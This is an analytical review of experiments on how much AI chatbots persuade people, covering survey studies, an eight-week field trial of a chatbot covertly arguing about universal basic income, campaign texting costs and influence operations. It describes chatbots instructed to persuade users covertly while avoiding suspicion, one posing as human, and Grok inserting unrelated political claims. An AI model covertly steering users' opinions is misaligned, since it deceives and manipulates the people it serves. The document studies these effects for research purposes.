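If persuasion works through information, it depends on people taking the information in. Six replies of 294 words total nearly 1,800 words on a subject the reader did not choose, and someone who leaves after the first reply has seen only about a sixth of them.

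But they would probably lose much less than five-sixths of the effect. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a whole conversation did. In 2026, the slowed-down AI wrote less than a fifth as many words as the unrestricted models but had about 70% of their effect. Most of the persuasion seems to come from a modest amount of text, with further text adding less and less.

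Studies disagree on how much conversation itself adds to persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, so it probably has some advantage, at least with the models they used.

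The studies with the short message and the slow chat show that a text doesn't have to be long to persuade people, but they don't show whether people would read even a short one in ordinary life. Participants who received the message had agreed to read it. Those with the slow chatbot waited a minute and a half for each brief reply, yet they stayed for about as many turns as people with the fast one. Many might have closed the window if they hadn't been paid.

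How much attention readers must pay to be persuaded also depends on why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might add a little persuasion, or a larger number might raise the chance of including one that the reader finds convincing. In either case, the reader has to follow the arguments. Or readers may take a large number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, and then skimming might be enough.

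### Ranking models

In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and xAI's Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both policies, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were too close to rank reliably. A Claude model was also the most persuasive in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used British participants and different issues.

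These averages combine two sets of instructions, and the order of the leading models depends on the set used. GPT-5 was ahead of Claude with the simple instruction but far behind it with the information instruction. An evaluator has to try several instructions before ranking models, or the ranking may mostly reflect elicitation, the effort spent on drawing out a model's best performance.

Small changes to a model can matter more than its size. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that training a leading model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only about 3.2 points. They also found that a small open model became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when it generated at least a dozen candidate replies each turn and a second model selected the most persuasive one. Smaller models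 and new versions of old ones may therefore need their own tests.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such relative results should generalize even if the absolute effects do not. They cite evidence that effects among paid online participants correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative surveys. But people in representative surveys also receive the treatment researchers assign, so the evidence shows that rankings carry over to other people without showing that they carry over to other levels of engagement. A model that writes long, dense replies could be the most persuasive among paid participants but less persuasive than a livelier model when people are free to leave.

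### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier draft of the study by Lin and colleagues, give a similar figure for the United States. Conversations there shifted preferences between the presidential candidates by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of that shift remained after more than a month.

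The 2026 experiments had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policies five to ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

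Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, a 12.9-point effect would fall to about 0.1 after five months, below the range consistent with the follow-up. The comparison is rough because the one-month and later figures come from different studies and models.

A lasting effect also helps answer a common objection to survey experiments, that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that answers given out of politeness would be unlikely to last for months. This is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained, but it does not show that the other 11 were real changes of mind, because participants who forgot an argument would look the same in the data as participants who stopped being polite.

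The timing of a conversation can matter more to a risk estimate than the initial size of its effect. A conversation on the day before an election might have nearly its full effect on the vote, while one held in the spring might have very little by November. None of these studies tests whether repeated assigned conversations on the same issue keep the effect from fading.

### Donations and other actions

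People can easily change a rating on a screen, so critics can fairly ask whether assigned conversations affect anything else. One referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* complained that the study did not directly measure behaviour, such as turnout or donations.

The last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a chatbot about a neutral subject, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by 21 pence.

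This partly answers the critics. Participants gave up money they could have kept, so the conversation affected more than what they were willing to say. They may have given more to look generous to the researchers, but this would probably have affected the canvassers' group too, and the AI still raised three times as much. However, £1 is a small sum that participants had only just received, and few people object to helping children. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

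Political behaviour may be harder to influence. In the Google DeepMind studies, participants could sign a petition on the policy they had discussed, or donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. They did not know that the petition and the campaign group were invented. People who had talked to the AI were more likely to agree to sign than those who had read the cards, but donations did not differ significantly. In finance, by contrast, the conversation made people more willing to stake a bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen.

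Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, and conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action. They therefore told the AI in the charity experiment to explain what a donation would achieve, rather than use the strategy that had worked best on opinions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could get people to donate or protest would have to measure that directly.

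### What the researchers say about ordinary use

Most of these teams acknowledge that their studies differ from ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues again question whether people would have long conversations outside a paid survey, and note that those who wouldn't volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. They add that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Google DeepMind says that its experiments are removed from real settings and involve no real harm.

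Nature Asia (2025), announcing the study by Lin and colleagues, noted that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not recur in real politics. One referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* thought that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Another worried that participants who stay to the end may be more receptive to AI than those who leave partway through. Both referees' concerns suggest that paid trials overstate the effect on the wider public, though the trials could also understate it.

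Chen and colleagues reach the more alarming conclusion that the growing persuasiveness of AI is a potential threat to democratic societies. They imagine someone gaining control of AI systems that people already rely on for political information and using them for mass persuasion. Such an attacker would not have to recruit an audience, which is one of the main obstacles that forced-engagement experiments leave out. But the attacker would still need political subjects to come up, which was guaranteed in these experiments.

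## An eight-week field trial of covert persuasion

The experiments described so far guaranteed that a conversation would take place and stay on the assigned subject. Velez and colleagues dropped that guarantee for one group of participants but kept it for another.

### The chatbot and the three groups

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform so that they could control its instructions. It had web search, a voice mode and most of the other features of ChatGPT or Claude. The default model was DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another AI model could bring a document from it describing their preferences, so that they didn't have to explain them again.

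The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing paid tasks on it, such as planning a trip or researching economic data. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Survey experiments use an unfamiliar chatbot, so they might understate how persuasive a trusted one could be.

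In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422, the chatbot covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. A control group of 1,106 used the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but their final survey, at the end of the eight weeks, included one openly persuasive conversation about UBI. Everyone else chatted about autumn instead.

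Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Elected officials rarely discuss it, which probably leaves many people without fixed opinions, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The covert instruction told the model to look for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. If no opening arose, it was not to bring up UBI. Another model checked each mention, and if a closing paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted it before the participant saw it.

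### How often the subject came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI at least once. When they tested the final instruction on 100 opening messages from real conversations, the chatbot raised UBI in 30% when told to argue for it and 23% when told to argue against it. During the eight-week trial, it raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations. The paid tasks in the first month had included economic research, which may explain part of the drop.

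After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and, a week later, suggested conversations about economics and finance on its home page. By the end, 60% had encountered UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

All three groups saw the new features, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the 60% comes from a platform that was nudging its users towards economics. The one-third reached in the first five weeks is closer to ordinary use, though even then the researchers were paying people to hold ten conversations a week.

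Some conversations mentioned UBI without the chatbot arguing its assigned side. When assigned to oppose the policy, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. The researchers classified it as arguing its assigned side at least once with 44% of the covert group, which averaged 1.2 such conversations per person over the whole period. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who received the argument by 51 percentage points.

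Other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances to persuade. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, and economic problems another 1.8%. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7%, immigration for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%. Only about 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the trial ended just weeks before them. Members of the covert group averaged about 65 conversations each, so at the rate for abortion, at most 3 people in 100 would have raised the subject.

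### Two effects in one sample

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about UBI before and after the embedded chat. About 81% of each group responded. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), which was barely statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test. The researchers had detected no effect and no upward trend in seven weekly surveys during the trial.

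The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). To make both effects easier to interpret, the researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical ballot. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points (17 to 25). Covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7), so on this measure alone the effect could be zero.

The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the covert effect is close to zero. If the true covert effect were at the top of its interval, the ratio would be about five.

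Both models could shift attitudes in assigned conversations, so poor models do not explain the small covert effect. Before the launch, Velez and colleagues tested them on 1,000 people recruited through Prolific, and one assigned conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Both effects are well above the 0.36 SD in the main trial, so the effect of an assigned conversation can vary by a factor of about two across samples and settings.

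### Splitting the tenfold gap

Part of the gap arises because many people in the covert group never received the argument. The complier average causal effect of 0.068 SD allows for this, so the gap splits into two factors:

0.36 ÷ 0.034 = (1 ÷ 0.51) × (0.36 ÷ 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.3

Non-receipt accounts for a factor of about two. The other factor of about five remains even among people the argument reached.

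An evaluator who had only the result of the open conversation might try to predict the covert effect by multiplying that result by the share of people reached. Even with the exact share, the prediction would be 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18 SD, which is about five times the observed effect and far above the top of its confidence interval. On the hypothetical ballot, the same method predicts a shift of nearly 11 points, compared with the 1 point observed.

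The discount may have failed because the people reached received a smaller dose than in the open conversation, or because they were harder to persuade than the average participant. In a related analysis, Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations before the trial to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

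Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message had little effect even when people received it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the comparison was too imprecise to detect a difference that small. It therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from repetition or a modest difference in how persuadable the two groups were.

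The difference in dose is much clearer. An open conversation was entirely about UBI and came immediately before the final questions, while a covert mention was a remark in a conversation about something else, possibly weeks earlier.

### Shorter mentions and weaker arguments

In covert conversations that raised UBI, the sentences naming it had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations. These counts leave out sentences that argued about UBI without naming it. The open conversations probably had more of those, so the real difference in length is likely to be greater than fourfold.

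If persuasion were proportional to length, the shorter text would reduce the effect from 0.36 SD to about 0.09, close to the observed 0.068. But in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the slowed-down AI lost a much smaller share of its effect than of its length. A covert mention was about as long as one of that AI's replies. The experiments don't show how persuasive a single reply would have been, because even the slowed-down AI wrote about six, all on the assigned policy.

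They do suggest that a few facts can have a substantial effect in a conversation devoted to the subject. Before coaching, the competitive debaters made only about three checkable claims per conversation, yet they moved opinion about 60% as much as the AI did. They could also answer objections and return to a point the other person had missed. The covert chatbot was told to raise UBI at most once and then move on, so it lost these advantages as well as the chance to present more facts.

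A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran during the first month helps separate the effect of hiding a conversation's purpose from the effect of leaving its subject to chance. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a randomly chosen half, the chatbot argued that social media benefits mental health, without revealing that it had been told to do so. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD.

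| Form of persuasion | Who chose the subject | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation about UBI | Researchers | 0.36 |
| Covert argument about social media | Researchers | 0.17 |
| Covert mentions of UBI, among people they reached | Participants | 0.068 |
| Covert mentions of UBI, among everyone assigned | Participants | 0.034 |

Covert persuasion can evidently work when people are paid to discuss the topic. The 0.17 is an average over everyone assigned, including any who skipped the task. But the comparison with UBI is rough, because the topics differ and the pilot's comparison group heard a balanced case instead of nothing. The pilot's instruction also let the model keep arguing for as long as the participant wanted to talk about social media.

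### Fading before the survey

Participants in the open conversation answered the final questions right after it, when its effect was strongest. Someone in the covert group might have read two sentences about UBI in August and not answered until the end of September.

To check how much this mattered, Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey. In this subgroup, assignment to covert persuasion had an effect of 0.099 SD, nearly three times the effect in the full sample. The complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. With a seven-day window, the complier effect fell to 0.087 SD.

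Taken at face value, these figures mean that fading explains another factor of about two, leaving a factor of about two and a half unexplained. But the researchers defined the subgroup by what people did after random assignment, and they warn against reading the estimates as causal. People who discussed money or work on the day of the survey may differ from the rest. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the complier effect from about 0.04 to 0.24.

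Fading alone also doesn't easily explain the larger effect in the 24-hour subgroup, because most people in it had probably not read a fresh argument. By the researchers' count, the covert chatbot mentioned UBI in 11% of the conversations that gave it an opening. Some of the larger effect may be luck.

The social media pilot measures fading more cleanly because the researchers followed up everyone they had assigned. The effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks and to between 0.06 and 0.08 after five to eight weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

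About 40% of the pilot's effect had therefore faded after three weeks. If every covert argument about UBI had been three weeks old at the time of the survey and had faded at that rate, the original complier effect would have been about 0.12 SD. Some arguments were older, but many were more recent, since nearly half of the people who ever encountered UBI first did so in the last three weeks. Fading probably accounts for less than a factor of two in the gap between the covert arguments and the open conversation, which would still have been about three times as effective.

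### Restraint and the cost of being noticed

Velez and colleagues limited how often the chatbot raised UBI and how hard it argued, because a company trying to influence its users covertly would have to avoid arousing suspicion. They give the example of xAI's Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them.

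A shopping experiment shows that telling a chatbot to be subtle can make it less persuasive when everyone is already engaged. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book, most of them with a chatbot's help. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot only listed these first, 26.8% of participants picked one, compared with 61.2% when it actively promoted them. The figure fell to 40.7% when the researchers also told the chatbot to be subtle and hide its intent.

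Restraint removed about 60% of the increase from active promotion. It also made the promotion harder to spot: participants' average accuracy at identifying the sponsored books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. Choosing a free book is very different from changing one's mind about welfare policy, so we can't assume the 60% applies to the UBI trial. Still, a loss of that size would account for most of the gap that non-receipt and fading leave unexplained.

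Even with the restrained chatbot, people in the covert group were more inclined than the control group to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend (by 0.11 SD each). All four differences are small and only just reached statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

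Participants did not act on this reluctance during the trial. Members of the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the platform about as much. But the researchers were paying them to hold ten conversations a week, so a fall in use would have been hard to see. Outside the trial, someone mildly put off by a free chatbot can easily switch to another.

A more forceful approach would probably drive away more users. People rated the openly persuasive conversation as more biased than the control group rated its chat about autumn, by 1.28 SD. Velez and colleagues also generated openly persuasive replies to messages that participants had sent. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than these on average.

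The open conversation persuaded people even though they noticed what it was doing. A company that hides its purpose may therefore be more worried about losing customers or attracting regulators than about failing to persuade people. Velez and colleagues conclude that meaningful persuasion would require an open effort, which regulators and users could more easily resist.

The trial cannot fully separate the effects of brevity, weaker argument and restraint, because a single instruction kept the mentions short, limited how hard the chatbot could argue and required it to wait for an opening. To measure how much each reduces persuasion, researchers would have to vary them independently, for example by allowing some chatbots five sentences instead of two while keeping the rule about openings.

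### Limits in both directions

Several features of the trial probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Participants were paid to use the chatbot, the platform steered them towards economics, and views on the issue should be relatively easy to change. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. They tested only one issue, so the size of the difference is unknown.

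The sample's effect on the results is harder to judge. Participants were more politically active than registered voters in general: 83% voted in 2024, compared with 72% of everyone on the voter files. They may have been more likely to talk about policy and less likely to change their minds about it.

Participants also knew they were in a study and were told in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. Such warnings can make persuasion much less effective. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points when participants saw no notice and 13.1 when they saw a label identifying it as AI. When they also saw its instructions to persuade them, the effect was 6.3 points. In a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe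 and Robison (2026) found that a short message describing ChatGPT as biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive.

The consent form was much vaguer than either of these warnings, and participants had read it weeks before the covert persuasion began. It may have made them somewhat more guarded than ordinary users, but it probably explains little of the tenfold gap, because the people who had the open conversation had read the same form.

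A determined company could also do more than the researchers, who changed only the chatbot's written instructions and did not train the model to persuade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. A gain of that size would raise the covert effect from 0.034 to only about 0.05 SD. However, those methods improved what a model said in an assigned conversation. Training a model to find or create more chances to persuade might have a larger effect, but this trial did not test that.

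Velez and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as a chatbot that draws on biased sources or leans left or right on many issues. A general slant would give the chatbot far more chances to influence people than UBI did. It would also change answers on many subjects, so outside auditors would have more chances to detect it by comparing responses to the same questions over time.

The trial also does not show how long either effect would have lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, they did not remeasure the effect of the open conversation, which was much larger and would probably have faded too.

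Velez and colleagues point out that even a covert effect this small could matter in a close election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on recent experiments, makes the same point and estimates that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. A covert shift of 1 point would be substantial by that standard, if the true effect is that large and carries over from UBI to candidates.

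It would also have to reach enough voters. The 1-point estimate applies to people who use one company's chatbot about ten times a week. If a quarter of voters did so and the chatbot pushed them all in the same direction, the vote would shift by about a quarter of a point. The margin between two candidates would change by about half a point, which could decide only a very close race.

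## What it costs to get people into a persuasive conversation

A campaign that wants to persuade voters openly with a chatbot must first get them to talk to it, and survey experiments don't count the cost of doing so. Zhongren Chen of Yale University and colleagues tried to estimate that cost in a study released as a preprint in 2025 and published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026. Hedrih reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026) that the published version puts the cost at $48 to $75 for each voter a chatbot persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. (The preprint gives $48 to $74.) Whether the chatbot is cheaper depends on how much of each effect measured in a survey one assumes would also occur outside it.

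### Two survey experiments

In December 2024, the researchers recruited 5,150 people through Prolific. One group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the resident tuition rate at state colleges. Two other groups discussed the policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself as an AI to one group and posed as a human to the other. A control group watched an unrelated video.

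The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive, and whether the chatbot said it was an AI made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated each one's effect at about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and 5 points a month later, when about a third of participants did not respond. Those figures are close to the average across three immigration questions. On the tuition question alone, the chatbot's effect was about 16 points at first and 7 a month later.

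The second experiment, in March 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second advertisements on three issues. The chatbot did slightly better than the advertisement on tuition fees (20.3 points against 19.1) and on opposing a $15 minimum wage (12.5 against 9.7). It did worse on letting transgender people use the restroom that matches their gender (6.0 against 9.8). Averaged across the three issues, the difference was a tenth of a point. Newer models have since outperformed advertisements in a similar test by Chen and colleagues, but the cost estimates assume that chatbot and video are equally persuasive once people are paying attention.

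### Three ways to find an audience

The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot outside the survey. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that offered no payment. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot. With 5 cents per conversation for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If the conversations had the same 5-point lasting effect as those in the survey, one in 20 would produce a persuaded voter:

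$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

"Voter" is a loose term here, because the survey measured agreement with a policy and nobody observed a vote.

In March the researchers offered a $1 gift card. Of the 248 people who took the survey, 102 wrote at least one statement to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. The researchers spent $168 on gift cards, so at least 66 people collected one without writing anything to the chatbot. With $96.35 for advertising, the total cost was $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded voter. Counting only the 73 longer conversations raises the cost per persuaded voter to about $73, which removes nearly all the saving from paying people.

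The cheapest option was Prolific, at $2.39 per conversation and $48 per persuaded voter. A campaign using Prolific would be paying for the same forced engagement as in the survey, so the survey's effect size should apply fairly well. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. A campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes, scattered across the country.

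Meta could supply far more people, but the assumed effect is harder to defend for them. Survey participants typically wrote four or five messages, while the $74 and $53 estimates include anyone who wrote at least one. The researchers also compared transcripts and found signs that Prolific users were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement, 0.9% had a conversation of two or more statements. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. The researchers think this may be an upper limit because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

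### How a video came to cost $100

For the comparison, the researchers assumed that a campaign would pay $50 per thousand showings of an unskippable YouTube ad, and that the video would keep only 1% of its 5-point survey effect. At that rate, the ad would persuade one voter per 2,000 showings, which would cost $100.

The 1% comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The researchers described a video that had moved opinion by 16 points in an experiment, and asked how much of that effect would remain a day after someone saw it as an unskippable advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. The researchers chose the lowest answer because earlier field experiments had often found minimal effects from campaign contact, and because practitioners tend to be overconfident about what persuades people.

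Those are fair reasons to go below the median. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. Some difference is reasonable, because someone typing replies must be paying some attention, while someone waiting for an advertisement to end can look away. Whether the chatbot comes out ahead depends on how large that difference is.

Because the same 5-point effect enters both calculations, it cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the price of a conversation ($2.39 to $3.68) against the price of a showing (5 cents). The chatbot is cheaper only if:

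share of its effect the chatbot keeps ÷ share the video keeps > price of a conversation ÷ price of a showing ≈ 48 to 74

Under the researchers' assumptions, the left side is 100, so the chatbot does better. But if the video keeps just over 2% of its effect, it does better than the chatbot under all three ways of recruiting people, even if the chatbot keeps all of its effect.

| Video keeps | Chatbot keeps | Cost per voter, video | Cost per voter, chatbot |
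|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| 1% | 50% | $100 | $96–148 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–530 |

The last row is only an illustration, because nobody asked the experts about chatbots. That discount would be too large for Prolific, where a campaign would be paying the same kind of people to do the same thing, but it may not be too large for someone who clicks on a Meta advertisement, types one sentence and leaves.

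The assumed price of advertising also favours the chatbot. According to Google, unskippable advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings. At those prices, the video costs $5 to $16 per voter, even with the 1% discount. The assumed $50 came from practitioners' experience in the 2024 election, when many campaigns were competing for space. The researchers bought their Meta advertisements in a quiet February for about $14 per thousand accounts reached. If they had paid $50, the unpaid conversations would have cost about $265 per persuaded voter.

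The study also concludes that video is easier to scale up, but the 1% discount weakens its argument. At that discount, the video would persuade one voter per 2,000 showings, barely better than the paid Meta advertisement's rate of about one per 2,300. At the median discount, it would persuade about one viewer in 140. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people, which would produce some 294,000 votes at the median discount, compared with 21,000 at the 1% discount.

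Doubling the chatbot's persuasive effect only halves the cost. To compete with a video that keeps the same share of its effect, the chatbot would have to be about 50 times as persuasive, or conversations would have to become much cheaper.

### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have tried to make conversations with voters cheaper by holding them over text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

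Few people respond when a campaign contacts them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites CBS's figures for one campaign, in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At most about 1 in 300 of the people contacted therefore stayed engaged that long.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a chatbot text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 (roughly 0.9%) responded. If one in 20 of them changed their vote, the group gained about 500 votes. The 13-point immediate effect may be a better guide because the texts came shortly before the election, and it would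 give about 1,300 votes. Taylor won easily, so neither number would have changed the result.

A company that sells this service gives a more favorable account. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also says the company sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. These figures are consistent if people received several texts each or if a single reply doesn't count as a conversation.

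The people who stay are harder to interpret than those who ignore the message. They could be undecided voters with real questions, committed supporters, or opponents trying to make the chatbot say something embarrassing, and the reported figures do not separate these groups. Someone who keeps texting for an hour may read much more than participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose conversations averaged nine minutes, but the figures do not include any change in opinion.

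Low response rates also reflect what people think of campaign texts in general. One Ohio voter told NPR that she received up to five a day and felt "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting had worked until campaigns overused it. A Republican strategist said that a human almost always writes the first message and AI takes over when the recipient answers. Many people who ignore such a text are therefore refusing to talk to a campaign, without knowing that an AI would have replied. Researchers have to vary the use of AI separately to find out whether it puts people off.

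### How people judge the approach

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a campaign that wanted to contact them about an issue they considered highly important. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or to persuade, and whether a human or a chatbot would talk to them.

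Both persuasive intent and the use of AI made people find the contact less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. People also trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. But persuasive intent reduced willingness to take part only in the United Kingdom, and the use of AI did not detectably reduce it in either country.

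This suggests that people can disapprove of AI outreach and still be about as likely to join in. However, participants were judging a description, and agreeing to a hypothetical conversation takes no time or effort. They also knew from the start what the campaign wanted and who would be talking. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch included this information because disclosure rules are spreading. California and North Dakota, for example, already require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant.

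The damage to trust could matter more than the response rate, because it may also affect people who never reply. If 1% of recipients talk to the chatbot and one in 20 of those changes their mind, the campaign gains one supporter per 2,000 people contacted. It would lose that gain if one person in 2,000 turned against the candidate out of irritation. The estimates of cost per persuaded voter don't include any such losses.

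### Influence operations and their audiences

Governments that run covert influence operations don't risk annoying customers, but they still need an audience. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

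Tadepalli's other example comes from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts the accounts changed anyone's mind but has no measurement of their effect.

The five operations fit the view that attention is the scarce resource, but they are weak evidence about what a skilled operator could do now. OpenAI published the first of these reports in 2024, before today's models existed. It can report only the operations it detects on its own service, so the list could be missing the most skilful ones and any that use other companies' models.

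### Why election results cannot settle the question

Tadepalli also looks for evidence of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

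This is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The last polls would already reflect any earlier persuasion. Polling errors can also come from who answers surveys or who turns out to vote, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a one-point effect in the other. The Republicans may also have advertised most where they were already in trouble, and nobody can observe how the same races would have gone without the advertisements.

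The spending figures also cover advertisements made with AI rather than conversations with it, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect. Few campaigns used chatbots, and the response rates imply effects far too small to see in an election result. Even in a randomized trial, researchers would need about 16 million people in each group to detect one changed vote per 2,000 people texted with the usual 80% power, and they would have to know how everyone voted.

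### Two readings of the missing effects

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world, because participants have volunteered their attention and tend to trust the chatbot. He also suspects that people who agree to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is plausible, but the studies he cites did not test it. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

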